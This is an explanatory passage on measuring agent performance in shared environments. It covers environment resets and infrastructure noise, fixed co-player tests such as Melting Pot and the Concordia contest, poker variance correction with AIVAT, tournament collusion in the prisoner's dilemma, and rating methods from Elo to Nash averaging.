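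They also checked the public documents of ten agent benchmarks, including WebArena, SWE-bench and τ-bench. Eight sets of documents clearly explained how the environment was reset or why it was deliberately kept, and two explained this in part. Only three contained clear evidence that evaluators could count the runs separately. The other seven described some form of reset or fresh set-up but didn't fully explain what it covered or how it was checked. OSWorld, for instance, returns its virtual machine to a saved state before each task, but its documents don't cover services outside that machine.

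Unfinished work was the least well documented. Six benchmarks didn't say what happens to operations still running when the agent stops, two gave a partial answer, and the question didn't arise for the other two. Casheekar and Tangirala picked the ten benchmarks to cover a range of cases, and one reviewer coded the documents, so the counts aren't a survey of the field. Some benchmarks may also have unpublished safeguards. If runs are still connected, the evaluator can model the connection or analyse those runs as one group.

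### Sharing a machine

Runs with separate files and accounts may still share processors and memory. Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows that the computing power available to an agent can change its score by several points. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest stopped a run as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended allowance, and the loosest had no cap. Without a cap, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under the strictest setting, and infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

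Most of the gain came from giving the agent more memory to work with. Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommended allowance reduced crashes but didn't measurably change the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the agent could use methods that needed more memory. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of software and, under tight limits, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The memory limit can therefore favour one model over another.

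The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

Anthropic varied how much each run was allowed to use, which isn't quite the same as having other runs compete for it. In *AgBench*, Han, Saikumar and colleagues (2026) measured that competition directly by giving agents 60 tasks on a desktop computer, first one at a time and then up to eight at once. Each task had its own container, a sealed-off software environment, but all the containers shared the machine. The table gives the number of tasks solved in each of three repetitions.

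| Where the agent's language model ran | One task at a time | Up to eight at once |
|---|---|---|
| On the same computer | 35, 35, 41 | 12, 12, 11 |
| On a cloud service | 50, 47, 49 | 48, 48, 43 |

The local agent lost about two thirds of its score, although no run could see another's files. The main cause, as in the orchard, was a limited supply, in this case of memory. A language model keeps a working record of the text it has processed, and the simultaneous runs shared one pool of memory for these records. The pool could hold 65,536 tokens, or word fragments, the same as the limit for a single agent. With eight agents sharing it, a run could run out of space while well below its own limit, and fail.

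On a second computer, the pool was eight times as large and these errors disappeared. But the agents there waited longer for the model, and many ran out of time. The local agent's score fell from 31 to 22.

The load also widened the gap between the two agents. In the first repetition, the cloud agent led by 15 tasks when tasks ran one at a time and by 36 when up to eight ran at once. An evaluator who tested the agents only under load would overstate the difference between their solo abilities. The agents also used different models, so the gap can't be attributed solely to running one of them locally.

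Even runs on a large cloud service can affect one another slightly. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to servers processing requests in batches. The number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounding then gives slightly different totals. Occasionally the difference changes which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer diverges. The company sent the same question 1,000 times to a model set to always choose the most likely next word, and got 80 different answers. After engineers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Batching probably explains some of the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues still found under the same settings.

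Evaluators have several ways to limit contention:

- **Use a dedicated machine.** *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), whose scores depend on how fast a program responds, measures that speed with nothing else running.
- **Find a safe number of parallel runs.** In *AdvNet* (2026), which tests network software rather than AI agents, results became much more variable beyond eight parallel runs, so the researchers stopped at eight.
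- **Set generous limits.** Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to choose limits that don't affect the final scores, and it allows eight hours for every task.

Another option is to discard the runs that the infrastructure spoiled. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) excluded about 27% of the original trials from its analysis of Terminal-Bench results for this reason. Discarding runs can bias the success rate if the crashes aren't random. Suppose 50 of 100 runs succeed, and 6 of the other 50 crash but would have failed anyway. Dropping those 6 raises the success rate from 50% to 53%.

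### Skills that need company

All of these problems have technical remedies. A more basic problem is that an agent can't negotiate, coordinate or compete alone. Some games, such as *Agent Island*, have no solo version, and in others the solo version leaves out the behaviour being tested. A lone player in Clean Up has no rivals for the extra apples its cleaning produces, so its score can't show whether it would clean the river for anyone else.

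Some benchmarks that count as solo tests already contain another participant. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, so it uses a second language model to play the customer. That customer is a co-player, even though nobody scores it. In its guide, Anthropic also expects evaluators to need new techniques as agents increasingly work together.

A defender of solo scores can accept all this and still ask evaluators to report them, wherever they exist, alongside results from shared sessions. Solo scores are useful as a baseline even if experiments show that they predict those results poorly. B scored 20 in the three-way orchard session, which could mean that B is slow or that the orchard was crowded. B scored 40 alone, so sharing the orchard halved its harvest. Bargaining and voting have no solo baseline, so an evaluator has to choose other agents to test against.

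## Measuring agents beside a fixed set of co-players

When a solo test is impossible or leaves out the skill being measured, an evaluator can remove confounding by giving every agent the same co-players. The score then measures how well an agent does beside those co-players, which is narrower than its general ability but still well defined.

This approach suits agents that will work alongside others, such as a robot in a busy warehouse. It also makes new tests easier to create. Leibo and colleagues point out that building a new environment takes about as much work as designing a computer game, whereas changing the co-players gives the focal agent a new problem in an existing environment.

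### The co-players set the size of the gap

The small orchard with 60 apples illustrates what an evaluator can and can't learn from this kind of score. A picks 3 apples a minute, B picks 2 and C picks 1.

| Company | A scores | B scores | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Another copy of A | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| A crowd that picks 10 a minute | about 14 | 10 | about 4 |

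All four comparisons are fair because A and B have the same co-players in each row. A wins all four because the faster picker always wins in this orchard. If the co-players pick W apples a minute between them and the trees are picked bare, an agent that picks v apples a minute gets v/(v + W) of the apples. That fraction rises with v, whatever W is.

The size of A's lead, however, ranges from 4 apples to 20 depending on the co-player, though neither A nor B has changed. The claim "A is 5 apples better than B" is therefore incomplete unless it names the co-player, as in "beside C".

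### How Melting Pot builds a test

Melting Pot, which Leibo and colleagues released in 2021, turned this approach into a standard procedure for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each test, called a scenario, combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the game's map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of trained agents, called bots, that fill some of the player slots. The first version had 21 substrates and more than 80 scenarios, for two to sixteen players.

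A test runs as follows:

1. The developer trains a group of agents on the substrate, with no limit on practice. The agents never meet the bots.
2. The evaluator stops the agents' learning, puts some of them in the focal seats and fills the other seats with bots.
3. The evaluator runs the sessions and averages the returns of the focal players only.

With m focal players, the score is

(R_1 + R_2 + ... + R_m) / m

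where each R is an expected return, averaged over the agents and bots that the evaluator might draw for the seats. The bots' returns don't enter the score, so an agent gains nothing from being seated with rich neighbours unless it earns more itself.

Designers train a bot by rewarding it for particular events and then, if necessary, combine several learned behaviours with a few lines of code. One bot for Clean Up, the game with the polluted river, cleans only if other players are cleaning. The designers watched each candidate for 10 to 30 sessions and rejected any that didn't behave as intended.

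Scenarios come in three modes. Leibo and colleagues explain the need for them with the example of a self-driving car maker that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In visitor mode, bots outnumber the focal agents, which may have to pick up the bots' conventions. In resident mode, focal agents are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar bots. In universalization mode, every player is a copy of the same agent, which tests what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

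A visitor test with one focal seat controls for co-players better than a resident test does, because every agent tested has the same co-players. In a resident test, most of an agent's co-players come from its own training group. Comparing two resident scores, like comparing two self-play scores, is therefore a fair way to compare the groups but not the individual agents.

### Agents trained to share

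Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms. For all but the zero-sum games, they also trained agents with a "prosocial" version of each algorithm, in which the players shared their rewards.

On average, the prosocial agents did worse in the test scenarios. In two coordination games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, two of the prosocial versions had scored about as well in training as their selfish counterparts. When they played with unfamiliar bots, their scores fell closer to those of an agent that moves at random. They had trained only with cooperative partners and hadn't learned to deal with players who took advantage of them.

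The exception was Clean Up, where only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random, probably because selfish agents have little reason to clean the river. The researchers trained each version only once per substrate, so the result for any one substrate could be luck. The average over many substrates is better evidence.

Leibo and colleagues also used the bots' own returns to measure the agents' side effects, leaving out zero-sum games and resident scenarios. On average, bots earned more beside prosocial agents than beside selfish ones. An evaluator choosing agents to work among people might therefore prefer the prosocial agents, even though they scored lower. The prosocial agents did not help the bots in the chemistry and cooking games, where they had failed to learn the task. In Chicken, a game in which two aggressive players both do badly, the prosocial agents greatly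 raised the bots' average return but made the bots' returns slightly less equal.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou et al., 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. It also added roles, so players in the same game can have different views and actions. For such games, an evaluator has to hold both the focal agent's role and its co-players constant.

### Language models in the Concordia contest

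In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report a contest that applied the same design to language models. The agents described their intended actions in ordinary English, and a program called the game master decided what happened. They haggled over fruit, organised a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, agreed on a pub and played a reality show made up of small strategic games.

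Twenty-five teams entered the evaluation. Each team wrote only the scaffold, and every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. This removed one source of confounding, since no team could win by paying for a better model.

During development, teams could test their agents on public scenarios once a day. The organisers then scored the final entries on 14 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen, in both resident and visitor mode. They rescaled each score so that 0 was the lowest possible in that scenario and 1 the highest. The average agent scored 0.426.

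Because scores from different scenarios were hard to compare, the organisers ranked the agents by Elo, a chess rating system that the next section examines. The top five entrants then played a final against one another and a baseline called the rational agent, and the organisers recomputed the ratings.

| Agent | First stage: place of 26 | First stage: Elo | Final: place of 6 | Final: Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
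| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1588 | 6 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 1577 | 2 | 1538 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 | 1566 | 4 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 1564 | 1 | 1561 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 | 1562 | 3 | 1533 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 1477 | 5 | 1459 |

The first-stage winner, in2ai_megamind, finished last, below a baseline that it had led by 111 points. The winner was taehun_cgcal, which had placed fourth in the first stage. Some of this movement means little, because only 26 points separated the top five in the first stage. Elo also exaggerates in2ai_megamind's fall. When Smith and colleagues ranked the finalists by three voting methods instead, it came fourth, ahead of the baseline. All three methods still put taehun_cgcal first, so its win doesn't depend on the use of Elo.

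According to its developers, in2ai_megamind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, and taehun_cgcal looked for common ground while still pursuing its own profit. The first approach may have worked better against the organisers' bots than against other strong entrants, but we can't confirm this from the rankings.

### Swapping one agent for another

A more controlled way to compare two agents is to put them in the same seat in turn. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, proposed this for agents that must join teams they haven't trained with, like a footballer in a pick-up game. Their procedure needs a set of tasks and a pool of possible teammates:

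1. Draw a task at random.
2. Draw a team from the pool that can do the task to a minimum standard.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the empty place and record the team's score.
5. Put the second candidate in the same place, with the same teammates and task, and record the score again.
6. Repeat with new draws and add up each candidate's scores.

The candidate with the higher total is the better teammate, but only for those tasks and that pool. Stone and colleagues specify both the tasks and the pool when they state the result.

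Their procedure scores the team, which can hide individual differences just as pooled rewards do. Suppose B and C share the small orchard, and an evaluator replaces B with A. A picks 45 apples where B picked 40, but the team's total is still 60 because either pair clears the trees. In the larger orchard with 200 apples, the same swap raises the total from 60 to 80. An evaluator has to report whether the swap is meant to compare individual scores or team scores.

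An evaluator can make the comparison more precise by also reusing the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events. Both candidates then get the same map and the same lucky or unlucky events. If each candidate's score has variance σ² and the paired scores have correlation r, the difference between them has variance

2σ²(1 − r)

Without a shared seed, r is zero if the sessions are independent. If sharing a seed raises r to 0.8, the variance falls to a fifth, and the evaluator needs a fifth as many sessions for the same precision.

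The seed helps less once the two sessions diverge. If A opens a box that B leaves shut, the simulator may use an extra random number, which would change every later chance event. A programmer can limit this by giving each source of chance, and each co-player, its own sequence of random numbers. If the sequences still diverge, the comparison remains fair but becomes noisier. Co-players that run on a shared cloud service are harder to control because their replies can vary even with identical settings (see the previous section).

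### Duplicate deals and the AIVAT correction

Card players have long used a similar method to reduce the effect of luck. In a duplicate deal, two sides play the same cards twice and swap hands in between, so a side dealt good cards in one game plays against them in the other. Two programs can do this easily if the evaluator clears their memories between games. A person would remember the cards, so a human team usually needs two players, who play opposite sides of the deal at separate tables.

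Duplicate deals cancel the luck of the cards but not the luck in the players' own choices. Good poker players bluff at random, so a bluff may come at the right or wrong moment by chance. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) introduced a correction for both kinds of luck. They cite a match in which the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. Claudico lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

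AIVAT starts with an estimate of how much each situation is worth to a player. Whenever chance intervenes, it adjusts the player's result by

average estimated value before the event − estimated value after it

Suppose a player is equally likely to get a good hand, with an estimated value of 10 chips, or a bad one, with an estimated value of −10. The two estimates average zero. The player wins 12 chips with the good hand and loses 7 with the bad one. Subtracting each hand's estimated value from its result gives corrected results of 12 − 10 = 2 and −7 + 10 = 3. The average result is 2.5 chips before and after the correction, but the corrected results differ by 1 chip instead of 19.

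The estimate doesn't have to be accurate for the average to stay the same. If the estimated values of the hands were 4 and −4, the corrected results would be 8 and −3, which still average 2.5. A poor estimate removes less noise, but the corrections always average out to zero because the evaluator knows the true probability of each event. Burch and colleagues prove this for the full method, so a player can't improve its expected score by adapting its play to the correction.

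If the evaluator knows one player's policy, AIVAT can treat that player's random choices the same way it treats the deal. It also averages over the other cards the player might have held, given its actions. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, these steps reduced the standard deviation of a result from about 26 chips to about 8. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by more than a factor of ten.

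The correction works best when the estimate fits the players. Burch and colleagues tested it in Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker, with estimates from an agent's games against itself. The correction removed at least 99.8% of the standard deviation when that agent played itself, but only 48% to 75% when the opponent called or raised at random.

Like running more sessions, AIVAT makes a score more precise but can't correct for a difference in co-players.

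An estimate can also mislead if the evaluator chooses it after seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, demonstrated this with 10,000 poker hands from a well-known experiment. By tuning the estimate to the data, they made all 14 players appear to win about two big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger compulsory bet). Winning even a tenth of a big blind per hand is immense, and the players can't all win, because one player's gain is another's loss. Other estimates seemed to show, with overwhelming statistical significance, that every player had won, and also that every player had lost. They conclude that evaluators must fix the estimate before looking at the data.

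Kim and Sandholm also give less weight to hands where the estimate is uncertain. This reduced the number of hands needed by up to a further 43%, though it can introduce some bias.

### How researchers tested Pluribus

The hands came from tests of Pluribus, a six-player poker program described in Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019). Six-player poker is a good test case because theory helps less there than in two-player games. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can follow a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. If the players alternate seats, a player who does this will not lose on average against any opponent.

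With three or more players, there is no such guarantee. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a game in which players choose places on a ring and want to be as far from one another as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each player follows a different equilibrium, they may end up side by side. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong human players in practice, so their result depends on who those players were.

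Carnegie Mellon University describes two formats for Pluribus's poker matches against professionals. In one, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson separately played 5,000 hands each against five copies of Pluribus. In the other, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13.

The first format is a visitor test with the human in the focal seat. Pluribus used a fixed strategy that didn't adapt to its opponents, so both professionals faced the same co-players, and an evaluator can compare their results directly. The second format tests Pluribus itself, but its co-players were less constant because the line-up changed and human players can adapt.

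Pluribus lost money in the second format, but Kim and Sandholm explain that AIVAT showed it to be the stronger player. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* gives its win rate as 48 thousandths of a big blind per game, which must be the corrected figure. The conclusion that Pluribus was stronger therefore depends on the AIVAT estimate being sound. Kim and Sandholm say that the original results were correct and that they used the data only to demonstrate the danger.

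### When agents learn the test

When the co-players are fixed, developers may be tempted to build agents that do well against them but badly elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues deliberately trained such agents, called exploiters, directly on single test scenarios and used their scores as a rough upper limit on performance. The exploiters often got the top score, even though their training hadn't prepared them for any other co-players.

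Keeping the bots secret during training prevents developers from tuning their agents to them. In the Concordia contest, several teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues think the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. But secrecy becomes less effective as developers see more results, and an evaluator who introduces new bots has to retest the old agents before comparing them with new ones.

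A varied background population is also harder to overfit. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measure variety by the chance that two agents drawn from a population would act differently in the same situation. An evaluator could report this figure with the scores, since twenty bots that behave alike amount to little more than one. However, the figure does not measure whether the differences between bots matter to the focal agent.

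### Choosing co-players by a stated rule

*ZSC-Eval*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, offers a way to choose co-players based on what they demand of the focal agent. ZSC stands for zero-shot coordination, which means working with partners an agent has never met. The main test is Overcooked, a game in which players share a kitchen and earn points for the dishes they deliver.

The method first trains many candidate partners. Each gets the game's usual reward, with points added or subtracted for certain events, so that different partners develop different habits. A second agent trains beside each partner to become its best response, the policy that earns the most with that partner.

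They then choose partners whose best responses differ as much as possible, because testing with two partners that look different but call for the same behaviour from a teammate adds little. They count how often each best response triggers various events and use the counts to select a varied set. They also include earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

Finally, they divide the tested agent's return by the return of the best response with the same partner. Suppose an agent earns 40 with a partner that allows at most 50, and 60 with a partner that allows 120. Its ratios are 0.8 and 0.5, so it did better with the first partner even though it earned less. The overall score is the average of the middle half of these ratios.

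Wang and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with those from games with human partners. The table shows how five training methods ranked in one kitchen, Counter Circuit.

| Test partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Agents that imitate humans | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
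| Agents trained in self-play | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

The methods that ranked first and fourth with human partners swapped places with self-play partners, so the choice of partners changed the ranking, unlike in the orchard. In a second kitchen, the correlations were 0.90 for both ZSC-Eval and the imitators, and 0.70 for the self-play partners. With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking is enough to lower a correlation from 1.00 to 0.90, so these results are stronger evidence that poor partners can badly distort a ranking than that ZSC-Eval always ranks methods correctly.

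Under this rule, the evaluator still has to choose, at an earlier step, which events earn the partners extra points, and the test will miss any habit that nobody thought of. Wang and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that language models might help to design the rewards. Because the rule is written down, others can at least see the choice, change the list of events and run the test again. If the ranking holds across several reasonable lists, it depends less on any one evaluator's judgement.

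Developers could also use a public rule to generate practice partners. This does little harm if the partners resemble those the agent will meet in use, because the agent then learns the right skill. If they don't, the agent's score will rise without it becoming a better partner.

Even with a well-chosen set of co-players, an evaluator must decide how to combine the results. Leibo and colleagues note that a ranking depends on how much each scenario counts towards the total. An evaluator can therefore favour one agent by adding more partners that suit it. Reporting the score with each partner avoids this, but it doesn't produce the single figure that a leaderboard needs. Some evaluators let the entrants play one another instead of choosing co-players.

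## Rating agents against the whole field of entrants

The choice of co-players may determine which agent wins. In the Overcooked experiment by Wang and colleagues, changing the test partners was enough to swap the methods that ranked first and fourth. If there is no good reason to prefer one set of co-players, one response is to have every agent play every other entrant and base its score on all of those results.

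In a two-player round robin, any two entrants face the same opponents, except that each also plays the other. This removes most of the confounding within one tournament. Interference remains, so the scores still depend on who entered.

### Tournaments that turned on the entry list

The best-known examples use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Usually, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A match consists of many rounds of this game.

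Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, note that a simple program called tit-for-tat won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of this game. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. In their own tests, the same program faced different opponents, including newer strategies designed to do better, and came fourth in a field of 18.

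Weak entrants affect an agent's rating as much as strong ones do. *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings, 1999) set out the rules of a contest for programs that play rock-paper-scissors, also called RoShamBo. A program that throws at random breaks even on average against any opponent. Billings warned entrants that it would still finish "in the middle of the pack", because it can't exploit weaker programs. The field included plenty of those, since the organiser had added a set of "dummy bots" with exploitable habits (Billings, 2000).

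In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) replayed 43 programs from the RoShamBo contests in matches of 1,000 throws. One program always plays rock, and another takes its moves from the digits of pi. A program that plays at random averaged about 0 points per match, while Iocaine Powder, the 1999 winner, averaged 255 and Greenberg, the 2000 winner, averaged 288. If every other entrant had played at random, neither winner could have gained anything by predicting its opponents. Iocaine Powder finished third in 2000 against new opponents, according to *Roshambo*, the ICGA's page on the history of the contests.

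### Entrants that lose on purpose

In 2004, organisers recreated Axelrod's tournaments and allowed researchers to enter more than one program. A team from Southampton entered 112 of the 223 programs. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its winning solution let computer agents "collude, rather than compete with each other".

Rogers and colleagues, who built these programs, report that each one opened a match with a prearranged series of moves, which worked as a password. An ordinary team member that recognised its leader then cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected. Ordinary members defected throughout against outsiders. In a 200-round match, a leader therefore collected about 1,000 points from each ordinary member, while an outsider got about 200.

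Two rival entrants, Wolfgang Slany and Wolfgang Kienreich, had the same idea but fewer helpers. In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, they say they submitted more than 10,000 helpers for one of their teams and the organisers accepted one. They estimated how the standings would have changed if their group had been allowed 100 more helpers.

| Program | Actual place | Actual score | Estimated place with 100 more helpers | Estimated score |
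|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarSN (Southampton) | 1 | 117,057 | 3 | 137,057 |
| Grim | 4 | 100,611 | 6 | 120,611 |
| Omega tit for tat (Slany and Kienreich) | 5 | 100,604 | 7 | 120,604 |
| ADEPT (Slany and Kienreich) | 6 | 96,291 | 1 | 196,291 |

The helpers would have given ADEPT 100,000 extra points and the other three programs in the table 20,000 each, even though none of the four would have played differently.

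Southampton's helpers may also have affected the order of the outsiders. Grim cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the match. Slany and Kienreich attribute Grim's high ranking to the many helpers that always defected against outsiders. Grim stopped cooperating with them after their first defection, while more forgiving programs lost points in attempts to restore cooperation.

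To measure the effect of team size, Rogers and colleagues added teams of different sizes to their field of 18 strategies, with one move in ten going wrong at random. The leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders after its opening moves, so an ordinary tit-for-tat player in the same field serves as a comparison. Scores are average points per round.

| Team size, including the leader | Leader | Ordinary tit-for-tat | Best outsider |
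|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.344 | 2.207 | 2.347 |
| 3 | 2.427 | 2.168 | 2.298 |
| 4 | 2.503 | 2.133 | 2.256 |
| 5 | 2.568 | 2.103 | 2.218 |

With five members, the team won 96% of the tournaments. Repeatedly eliminating the entrant with the lowest running total didn't prevent this. Under that format, teams of three or more won every tournament, because the helpers cooperated with one another and outlasted most outsiders.

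Organisers can try to ban collusion. In 1999, Billings allowed one person to submit several entries only if none lost heavily to another to "stack the results". But Slany and Kienreich argue that no general procedure can decide whether a set of programs is colluding. They had trouble judging even a single case in 2005, when they suspected two low-scoring programs of helping the winner, then found that these programs had also given points to their own entry, probably by accident.

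In these contests, weak programs gave points away in separate matches, but in three-player poker this happens within a single session. If the house takes no fee, the three results add up to zero, so when a weak player loses 30 chips, the other two gain 30 between them. Suppose A usually beats B when they play alone, but B is better at exploiting the weak player. B might then win 20 chips at the three-player table and A only 10. If a stronger player replaced the weak one, A might finish ahead of B.

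### The match-up table and Elo

The results of a tournament in a two-player game fit naturally in a table with a row and a column for every agent. The entry M_ij is agent i's average payoff against agent j. Lanctot and colleagues filled in such a table for their 43 programs by averaging 1,000 matches for each pairing.

The simplest way to get one score per agent is to average its row. The average can hide a serious weakness, so Lanctot and colleagues also recorded each program's worst average loss to any other program. Phasenbott averaged 232 points per match and Biopic 196. But one opponent beat Phasenbott by 112 points on average, while Biopic's worst average loss was 37. Subtracting the worst loss from the average puts Biopic ahead, 160 to 121.

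Elo, the chess rating system that the Concordia organisers used, also reduces the table to one number per agent. It uses the ratings r_i and r_j to predict the result of a match:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and a lead of 111 points gives about 65%. After each match, the system adjusts both ratings according to how surprising the result was:

new r_i = r_i + K × (result − predicted chance)

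The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is often 16 or 32. With K = 32, an agent with a 65% chance of winning gains about 11 points if it wins and loses about 21 if it doesn't.

Elo is useful when skill runs along a single scale. If A beats B twice for every loss, and B does the same to C, the formula implies that A beats C four times for every loss. But suppose C beats A twice for every loss instead. All three agents then win half their matches, so they get the same rating, and Elo wrongly predicts an even chance in every match.

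Such cycles also occur outside toy games. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues examined results from seven versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. They looked more closely at Zen and two AlphaGo versions, one using a network that evaluates positions and the other a network that proposes moves.

| Match | Share won by the first program | Elo's prediction | Extended Elo's prediction |
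|---|---|---|---|
| Position network v. move network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Move network v. Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v. position network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo favoured the wrong program in two of the three matches. The extended version gives each agent two more numbers, a and b, and adds the term a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j to the difference in ratings. If the points (a, b) for three agents are spaced evenly around a circle, each agent can have an advantage over the next.

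Some of the improvement is unsurprising, because the extended version uses 24 numbers to describe 28 match-ups, while Elo uses eight. The extended version also gives up the single scale that makes Elo convenient for a leaderboard.

### A second rock player

Averages have another weakness. For example, three players might enter a rock-paper-scissors tournament in which one always plays rock, one always paper and one always scissors. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Each player beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three average 0.

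Now a second rock player enters. Paper beats both rocks and loses to scissors, so its average rises to (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = +1/3. Scissors beats paper and loses to both rocks, so its average falls to −1/3. The rocks tie with each other and still average 0. Paper leads the table and scissors is last, although none of the original players has changed its strategy.

Elo has the same problem, since an agent's rating rises if someone enters many copies of an opponent it beats. This can happen unintentionally, because developers often enter several versions of one agent, and separate teams may build agents that behave almost identically.

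### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that copies make no difference. The method treats the match-up table as a game in its own right:

1. Two imaginary players each choose an agent from the field. They may choose at random, giving each agent a certain probability, or weight.
2. Each imaginary player's payoff is its agent's payoff against the other's agent, as recorded in the table.
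3. The evaluator finds a Nash equilibrium of this game, which here means a set of weights that no agent in the field can beat on average.
4. If several sets of weights qualify, the evaluator takes the one that spreads the weight most evenly, as measured by its entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i.
5. Each agent's score is its average payoff against opponents drawn with those weights, Σ_j M_ij p_j.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proves that step 4 always gives a single answer. In a two-player zero-sum game, any blend of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. If two different equilibria tied for the highest entropy, a blend of them would have even higher entropy, which is a contradiction.

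In the field with two rocks, paper breaks even only if the rocks' combined weight equals that of scissors, and scissors breaks even only if the rocks' combined weight equals that of paper. Rock, paper and scissors must therefore get a third each, and the most even choice gives each copy of rock a sixth.

| Player | Average with one rock | Average with two rocks | Nash weight with two rocks | Nash average with two rocks |
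|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Second rock | | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | +1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Paper's score, for example, is 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/3 = 0. With a hundred rocks, all the scores would still be 0, because the rocks would still share a third of the weight.

When the data are win rates, Balduzzi and colleagues first convert each one to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). An even match then counts as 0, and a 99% win rate counts as about 4.6.

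Nash averaging would also change the ranking of the random RoShamBo player. No agent can average above 0 against opponents weighted by the equilibrium, since an imaginary player would otherwise switch to that agent. The random player averages 0 against any opponents, so it ties for first place, whereas a plain average puts it in the middle of the field. The plain average rewards an agent for exploiting weak opponents, while Nash averaging mainly measures whether any other agent can beat it. Which is more useful depends on whether the agent will meet opponents worth exploiting.

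### What the equilibrium leaves out

If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, so the others are scored only on their matches against it. Suppose A, B and C from the small orchard compete in pairs, and the payoff is the difference in apples picked. If A beats B by 12 and C by 30, B scores −12 and C scores −30, and the match between B and C doesn't affect either score. Two agents that lose to A by the same margin would tie, even if one beat all the remaining entrants and the other lost to all of them.

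Agents that get any weight always tie at the top. Balduzzi and colleagues applied a version of the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, treating the games as opponents, and found that the human player tied with the best programs. They conclude that current programs had seemed better than people because the standard collection of games favours those programs. But the tie follows from the method and doesn't mean that the human and the programs were equally good at most of the games.

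The scores can also jump. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents in a near-cycle, which works out as follows for two nearby sets of win rates:

| | A's win rate against B | B's win rate against C | A's win rate against C | B's Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.6% | 81.6% | 49.5% | 0 |
| After | 81.9% | 81.9% | 50.5% | −1.51 |

Before the change, the cycle is intact and all three agents tie. Afterwards, A beats both opponents and gets all the weight, so B's score depends only on its heavy losses to A. A change of one percentage point in a match that B doesn't play causes this jump. Even after 10,000 games between A and C, the standard error of their win rate would be half a percentage point, so chance could easily determine which row the evaluator reports.

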